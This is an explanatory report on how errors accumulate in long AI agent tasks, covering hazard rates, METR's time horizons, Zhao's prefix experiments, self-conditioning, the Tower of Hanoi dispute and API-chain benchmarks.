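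This is a rate of fatal errors, like the one in the three-state model, and it leaves out mistakes that the agent repaired. If the logs also contain 120 repaired mistakes, there are 150 local failures in 5,000 steps, or 3%. At that rate, the product rule would predict that 78% of runs fail.

Disagreement about the decisive step hardly affects the overall failure rate, since each failed run still counts once. But it can completely change the rates for different kinds of node. Suppose that in all 30 failed runs, a worker made a mistake and a checker missed it, as in steps 5 and 6 of the invented log. One annotator could assign all 30 failures to the workers, and another could assign them all to the checkers. Labelling every local failure avoids this, because it counts both the worker's mistake and the checker's miss.

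Even then, the rate depends on how many annotators have to agree that a step failed. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 steps are marked as failures by at least one of three experts, and the experts agree as often as those in the study of 289 logs. The failure rate is then 10% if one vote is enough, 4.4% if two are needed and 1.6% if all three are. Under the product rule, the corresponding whole-tree failure rates for task A, the energy total with 13 nodes, would be 75%, 44% and 19%.

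## Whether the risk of failure changes during a run

Dividing failures by steps gives one rate for the whole run, such as the 0.71% per step in the last example. But an agent might make most of its fatal mistakes early, while it works out what the task is, or late, when its record has grown long. If we predict long runs from short ones, the product rule underestimates how often long tasks succeed when the risk falls during a run, and overestimates it when the risk rises.

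### Hazard rate and survival curve

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machine parts last, uses two quantities to describe the risk of failure during a run. The survival curve S(t) is the share of runs that have not failed by time t. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. In the table, three invented agents each start 1,000 runs of a three-hour task.

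| Runs that have not failed | Constant hazard | Falling hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 1 hour | 800 | 600 | 900 |
| After 2 hours | 640 | 480 | 720 |
| After 3 hours | 512 | 432 | 432 |

The agent with a constant hazard loses 20% of its remaining runs every hour. The agent with a falling hazard loses 40% in the first hour, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, while the agent with a rising hazard loses 10%, then 20%, then 40%. The agents with falling and rising hazards both complete 432 of 1,000 runs, so counting completed runs would not distinguish them.

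Assuming a constant hazard is another way of stating the product rule. More generally, the chance of reaching time t without a failure is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up from the start of the run to time t. Doubling the cumulative hazard squares the chance of success.

### METR's time horizon

Most of the evidence on agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%.

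METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

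The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many calls could do them in parallel. The measure therefore applies to long chains of dependent work rather than to wide trees of independent calls.

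In March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were left that the newest models couldn't do, a problem METR (2026) had acknowledged in January. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

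METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and shows that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

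The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons treating the human times as uncertain rather than exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

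### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves, namely that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests this is because a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from mistakes.

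Under this model, the horizon at success rate q is ln q / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as they did in the data Ord used, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

The constant-hazard curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one parameter fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of the predicted third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes,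 or that the data combined people of different ability.

### Weibull curves and a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step after a constant hazard:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by 24% if κ is 0.6 and by 35% if κ is 0.37.

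Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The table compares the three kinds of curve for GPT-5. The constant-hazard curve uses only the 50% horizon, while the other two pass through both published horizons.

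| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 13.8 hours | 33.8 hours |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are close together in the middle and far apart at the ends. In the table they differ only twofold at 99%, because both pass through the same two points. Ord reports a twentyfold difference at 99% between the curves Hamilton fitted separately, with the Weibull giving the shorter horizon. The log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

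### Why a curve across tasks can mislead

These curves all compare short tasks with long ones, but Ord's conclusion is about how risk changes during a single run. Zhao argues that the curves can't support that conclusion because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. Suppose also that each task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of one hour for hard tasks and 16 hours for easy ones.

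| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Apparent hazard per hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 4% |

In the last column, the hazard seems to fall from 27% to 4% per hour, although it doesn't change during any run. Between one and two hours, most of the drop in the average success rate comes from the hard tasks. By eight hours, the agent hardly ever completes a hard task, so the success rate on hard tasks can barely fall further, and the average falls at the slow rate of the easy tasks.

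Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that every log-logistic curve with β of at most 1 can result from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It can also result from tasks with rising hazards if their difficulties vary widely enough. If each task's hazard is a common hazard multiplied by the task's difficulty, the shape of the hazard within a task can have any value from β upwards for a log-logistic curve, and from κ upwards for a Weibull curve. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a true shape of 0.6, 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising hazard), even if the curve is measured perfectly.

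For METR's curves, β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how often a model fails them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same constant hazard, six runs of a task would all have the same outcome for at most about 7% of the tasks.

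Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relation between the two to be curved. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is another reason the curve might bend, unrelated to changes during a run.

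### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If they differ widely, an agent that succeeds at one of them once will probably succeed at it again. Zhao measures this by comparing the ordinary success curve with the pass^2 curve, which gives the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed.

Let Z be a task's difficulty, so that one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z × H(t)). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−Z × 2H(t)). That equals the chance of a single success on an equally difficult task that is long enough to have twice the cumulative hazard. With a constant hazard, such a task is twice as long. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, which is a Weibull shape of 2, it only has to be 1.4 times as long, and with a falling hazard of shape 0.5 it has to be four times as long.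 In general, if w is the shape within a task,

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/w) × t).

When task length is plotted on a log scale, the pass^2 curve is the ordinary curve shifted by 1/w doublings. A shift of one doubling indicates a constant hazard, a smaller shift indicates a rising hazard, and a larger shift indicates a falling hazard.

The mixture of hard and easy tasks passes this test. At one hour, pass^2 is (0.50² + 0.96²) / 2, or about 58%. A single run has the same success rate at two hours, so the shift is one doubling, as expected with constant hazards. If all one-hour tasks had instead had the same 73% chance of success, pass^2 would have been 53%. The single-run curve doesn't fall to 53% until about 2.6 hours, so the test would have correctly indicated a falling hazard.

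The method requires that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. It also requires an assumption about what long tasks have in common with short ones.

### The prefix assumption

METR's data never contain the same task at two lengths. To use them to describe how the risk of failure changes during a run, we have to treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, which means that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be if they were the whole task.

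Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Two very different accounts fit these results.

| Two-hour tasks | Prefix assumption holds | Long tasks are harder from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct after 1 hour | 80% | 60% |
| Correct after 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Hazard in the first hour | 20% | 40% |
| Hazard in the second hour | 38% | 17% |

The hazard nearly doubles during the run in one account and falls by more than half in the other. The second account is quite realistic, because a longer programming task may come with a larger codebase and longer instructions, which make even the first edit harder.

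End results can contradict the prefix assumption in special cases, such as when the agent does better on longer tasks. But Zhao proves that when end results are compatible with the assumption, no statistical method can use them to detect that it is false. If success falls with length, one can always draw a single survival curve through the results and treat each task as the beginning of the next longer one. Testing the assumption requires recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, preferably for the same task at two lengths.

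### Zhao's paired experiments

Zhao carried out this test with a task in which software can check every step. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers, a and b, and has to return the results of

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each step k. If the starting value is 3, a₁ is 2 and b₁ is 1, the first result is 7. Each 24-step task consisted of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, did 100 such pairs of tasks, with eight runs at each length.

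In the short version, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got all 24 steps right. In the long version, 573 of 800 (72%) got the same 24 steps right, a drop of 15.5 percentage points, so the prefix assumption was false here. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the long version for 65 of the 100 tasks, higher for 17 and equal for 18.

In two further experiments with Qwen3-8B on new tasks, the differences ranged from 9.5 to 14.0 points. In a fourth experiment, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and runs of 48 and 96 steps, the difference on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points. At 96 steps, 69 of the 800 runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the difference would have been at least 22.8 points.

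The extra mistakes came mostly later in the run. With the sampling settings that Qwen3-8B's developers recommend, accuracy on the first six steps was almost the same in 24-step and 48-step tasks. Of the runs that were still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 if the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% did if it continued to step 48.

A 48-step task has longer lists in the prompt and asks for more results. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhao gave some runs the long lists with an added sentence asking for only the first half of the values, and gave other runs short lists with the same sentence.

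| Source of the drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More results requested, without the added sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists account for more than the whole drop on Qwen3-8B, because the added sentence seemed to help slightly. On gpt-oss-20b, they account for 54% of the drop, with a 95% interval from 40% to 69%. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than in most studies of long inputs. But the model also wrote about 1.4 times as much, so it isn't clear whether it had more trouble finding the right entry or went wrong because it reasoned for longer.

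The same runs can be used to test whether the hazard rises, without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard of a 48-step run doesn't grow, its chance of being right through step 48 is at least the square of its chance of being right through step 24. In the first experiment, the share of fully correct runs was about 50 percentage points below this minimum. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, it was 13 points below. The hazard therefore rose during the run for at least some of the tasks.

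When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, the model's failure rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting a long chain into separate calls could do the same, but each call would need a correct starting value, and in practice someone or something has to check that value.

Estimates based on end results overstated how much the risk of failure rises during a run. In one comparison, completed tasks of different lengths gave a Weibull shape of 7.5, while checkpoints within the long runs gave 4.2. The estimate from end results was higher in all five comparisons, as one would expect if the early steps are also harder in longer tasks.

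These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails for agents. Both models are small, and the task is arithmetic with no tools, no environment and no chance to test the work. The experiments also give no way to convert the number of steps requested into hours of human work. The failure rate varied between sets of tasks. On steps 19 to 24 of a 24-step task, it was 1.8% in one experiment and 5.4% in another under the same conditions. The effect is not limited to chains, because a drop also appeared (3.6 points) when no step depended on another and the model had nothing to look up.

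### METR's data with repeated runs

Zhao also measured the shift between the single-run and pass^2 curves in METR's public data, which come in an older release with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. Interpreting the shift as a change in risk during a run requires five assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
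- The success curve is log-logistic.
- Decisions to repeat or exclude runs did not depend on their outcomes.
- The prefix assumption holds.

None of the main analyses found a shift clearly greater than one doubling, so the data give no evidence that the hazard falls during a run. For many leading models the shift was clearly less than one doubling, which indicates that the hazard rises. For GPT-5 it was 0.46 doublings in the newer release, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.76. Under the five assumptions, this means that GPT-5's cumulative hazard doubles when a task is 1.4 times as long.

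The interval was entirely below one for all five leading models in the older release and for nine of the ten in the newer release. Runs from the same batch might fail together, for instance because of an outage, and that would make the hazard seem to rise, so Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The interval was still below one for all five models in the older release, but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer release. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed, excluding those with estimated times, the interval included one for all ten models in the newer release.

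Other analyses that Zhao describes also suggest that the hazard rises during a run. Merlet Echavarría estimated from the same data that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single success, whereas a constant hazard in Zhao's model would make it four times shorter. An anonymous paper under review also found rising hazards after allowing for differences between tasks.

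All of these results are based on completed tasks, so they depend on the prefix assumption. Without it, a small shift may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, with long tasks harder from the start. Ord's conclusion that the hazard falls during a run is no longer supported, but nobody has shown that the hazard rises in real agent work. METR could test whether it changes by recording whether runs are still correct at fixed checkpoints and by giving agents some tasks at two lengths.

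### Reliability at 99%

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short. By the 3/n rule for rare failures, showing a success rate of at least 99% at a single length takes about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure, and the newer release has 228 tasks across all lengths. A few broken tasks could also change the result. If one task in 100 has a grader that rejects every correct solution, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

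Without such data, a 99% horizon is an extrapolation that depends largely on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. Curves with the same proportions as GPT-5's in the table above give about 9 minutes (log-logistic) or 4 minutes (Weibull). Knowing how the hazard changes during a run would not be enough to choose between these estimates, because the curve also depends on how much tasks differ.

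The growth of the 99% horizon is easier to predict than its length. In the web version of his 2025 essay, Ord points out that if a better model has a hazard lower by the same factor at all times, every horizon grows by that factor. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This expectation is reasonable, but it assumes that the rare failures on short tasks decline at the same rate as the common failures on long ones.

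A 99% horizon for a whole benchmark would also average over different kinds of task. In the mixture of hard and easy tasks, the 99% horizon is 1.6 minutes overall, but 52 seconds for the hard tasks and 14 minutes for the easy ones. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for such differences changed even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A developer who needs 99% reliability for one kind of job, such as reading energy reports, will learn more from testing on 300 different reports than from any published time horizon.

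## What experiments on long chains have found

Published time horizons come from tasks whose steps nobody has counted, so researchers study how errors build up by using artificial chains, in which they choose the number of dependent steps and software checks the results. In most of these experiments, errors built up faster than the product rule predicts, but in one large test of agents they built up more slowly.

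### The running-sum experiment

The running totals used earlier to illustrate step accuracy come from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who wanted to test how well a model carries out a plan separately from how well it makes one. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to the total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the words it is given are the plan, so the model only has to carry the plan out.

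One experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step.

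Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could be because the context grew longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured step accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They argue that this happens because training teaches language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

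Larger models handle long chains better than smaller ones, but they don't handle earlier errors better. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors planted in the history grew. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect in seven open models answering multiple-choice questions. When the context already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of them.

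Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Another is that reinforcement learning trains these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly. But in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, which also used reasoning models, the failure rate rose within a single long response.

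### Removing mistakes from the context

Sinha and colleagues also tried showing the model only its most recent turns. This improved accuracy, but it works only for tasks like this one, where the last total contains everything the next step needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped less. Gemma 3 models did better at first, then ran out of context because the checks were so long. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

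Deleting mistakes from the record is riskier for agents, because their actions change things outside the context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) states this problem in its title. For example, removing the renaming from the log would not help the agent that renamed its own account, because the account would still have the wrong name.

It is unclear how often self-conditioning makes agents fail. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated an earlier mistake until the run failed. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. The criterion is loose, since an agent may also repeat an action because it doesn't know what else to try.

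### How many steps fit into one call

In another version of the running-sum task, the model receives all the words at once and returns only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach that accuracy with more than six words. The table shows the results for models that reasoned first, along with the constant failure rate per step that would give the same result under the product rule.

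| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These are rates of uncorrected errors, because a model could repair a mistake in its reasoning before it answered. The steps also don't strictly form a chain, since a list of numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. The pattern was similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the models could multiply many more with it.

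These models are more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra probably could not have finished the week-long tasks in METR's latest update if its errors built up as quickly as those of Qwen3 32B.

### Different failure rates in the same chain

A single accuracy figure per step can hide large differences between the parts of a step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger with 400 entries and scored three parts of each step separately: numbering the entry, adding two integers, and reporting whether the entry's code had appeared before. The model answered without reasoning, and its own answers stayed in the context.

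In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never made a mistake in the numbering. It got about 0.4% to 0.5% of the additions or codes wrong, with no clear trend. For duplicate codes, the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

A rising hazard can mean that the later steps are harder, rather than that the model got worse at the same job. Part of this rise came from codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 entries, which could only occur late in a run and many of which the model missed. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 entries, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The rest of the rise came from new codes that the model reported as duplicates, which went from 1 case to 39.

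Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to one of the model's entry numbers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting upwards from the wrong number and never corrected it. This is inherited failure rather than self-conditioning, because each later step correctly added one.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment on long chains uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the chain.

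In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that such models have fundamental limits in reasoning.

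Some of this collapse follows from the product rule alone. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 0.5% of the time, however many disks there are.

| Disks | Moves | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Plotted against the number of disks, these figures look like a sudden breakdown, but the moves never get harder for this imaginary model.

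*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections, one of which was that models run into limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen therefore argues that models end their answers early rather than being cut off, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

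Shojaee and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by dropping the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that had merely stopped writing would have left a correct but incomplete list. Random sampling wasn't the cause either. With sampling turned off, DeepSeek-R1 already collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of the puzzles with sampling on.

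*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output objection directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new call from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and struggled from four disks on, mostly because they made legal moves that shifted disks back and forth.

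Lawsen correctly objected that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, but the study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but noted that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when choosing the moves is the hard part.

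The remaining objection was that the test measures execution rather than reasoning. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a model that reasons well should be able to follow the steps itself.

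Lawsen and Sinha and colleagues seem to be right that execution is the weak point on this puzzle. If the models already knew the procedure, that would explain why supplying it didn't help. A later system that took a vote on every move completed a puzzle with more than a million moves. But an execution error is still a failure for anyone who needs a model to carry out 255 steps.

A constant failure rate doesn't explain all of the collapse. If half of the runs with eight disks go wrong by move 40, a constant rate would have to be about 1.7% per move. At that rate, only 58% of five-disk puzzles would succeed, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. This rough calculation suggests that the moves in longer puzzles were riskier from early on, as the shared steps were in Zhao's longer arithmetic tasks.

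### Accuracy that holds and then falls

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula for chains in which accuracy stays high and then drops. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They suppose that attention is slightly imprecise and that the imprecision adds up over the length of a task. The output becomes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold, so short tasks almost always succeed. In the formula,

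accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

c is the length of the task, r is the amount of noise, and q is the number of different directions an error can take. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)). The table compares this case with the product rule for a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps.

| Steps | Product rule | Raju and Netrapalli's formula (q = 2) |
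|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The product rule fitted badly. They see the formula as an alternative to the view that long tasks make reasoning collapse. The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation, since other mechanisms could produce a similar shape.

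The drop is even more sudden in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, Stanford, May 2026), which tested 126 versions of language models on counting repeated symbols, such as a row of the letter a, without tools. The test starts at about 32 symbols and moves on to longer rows while the model's average error stays below 5% of the row's length. The longest row the model passes is its counting capacity.

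Models typically counted exactly up to a certain length and then began to guess, often giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 that were far from the correct count. All of them failed at lengths far below their context limits. Newer models could often count further. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens as ordinary ones, with little or no gain. In a harder test, where the model had to count only the records that matched a rule, the best result was 416 matches.

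Dai and Fan also examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 symbols. Up to that length, they could calculate the count from the activations with a simple linear formula, but beyond it the pattern disappeared. They conclude that models count with a limited number of internal states, like a person counting on their fingers.

The product rule does not predict such a sharp boundary, because under that rule each further symbol carries the same small risk. But Dai and Fan go too far in concluding that models can't reliably follow rules in general. Their task requires a model to keep a count without writing it down, whereas a chain of calls normally passes on each intermediate result as text. In Serval's ledger, where the model wrote the count at every step, a model with only 8 billion parameters got to 400 without a mistake.

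### Long chains of API calls

In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), long chains succeeded much more often than the product rule predicts. The benchmark tests agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data and requests. The researchers work at Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs. Each task starts with a request that has failed, for example because an access token has expired. The agent has to fix the problem, finish the job and report a result.

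The benchmark has 13 simulated environments, 11 of which contain a full chain of 20 subtasks. Nineteen models attempted every task five times. They passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. The 74% excludes two environments whose full chains no model passed. The grader in those environments checks steps that the instructions don't mention, so the failures may not reflect the models' ability. Including them lowers the chain pass rate to 61%.

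Wan and colleagues applied the product rule by multiplying each model's pass rates on the individual subtasks of an environment. The predicted pass rate for 20 subtasks averaged 41%, which was 33 percentage points below the actual rate.

The first possible explanation is selective grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on are correct, so the agent can get other subtasks wrong or skip them without failing. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls for 20 subtasks. The prediction of 41% corresponds to an average pass rate of 95.7% per subtask, and at that rate the product rule gives about 74% for a chain of seven. If only about seven of the 20 subtasks affected the grade, the product rule would account for the observed pass rate.

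The other cause is real competence. A model that handles the early subtasks in an environment tends to handle the later ones too, so failures are concentrated in a few runs. For instance, an agent that has worked out how to renew its access token doesn't have to work it out again. Wan and colleagues don't measure how much each cause contributes, but the low number of calls suggests that grading accounts for a good part of the gap.

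In 169 of the 219 failed runs (77%), the agent brought the environment into the correct final state but then reported a wrong value, left out a field or gave no answer in the required form. Two of the nine environments accounted for 167 of these 169 runs, so the result doesn't show a general weakness of agents.

Those two environments also account for nearly all of the decline from 93% to 74%. Agents passed 4% of the full chains in one and 18% in the other. In the remaining seven, they passed 92.5%, about the same as for single subtasks. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that longer chains of API calls are riskier in general. It is better evidence that a chain can fail because of one particular step, which multiplying average rates would not reveal.

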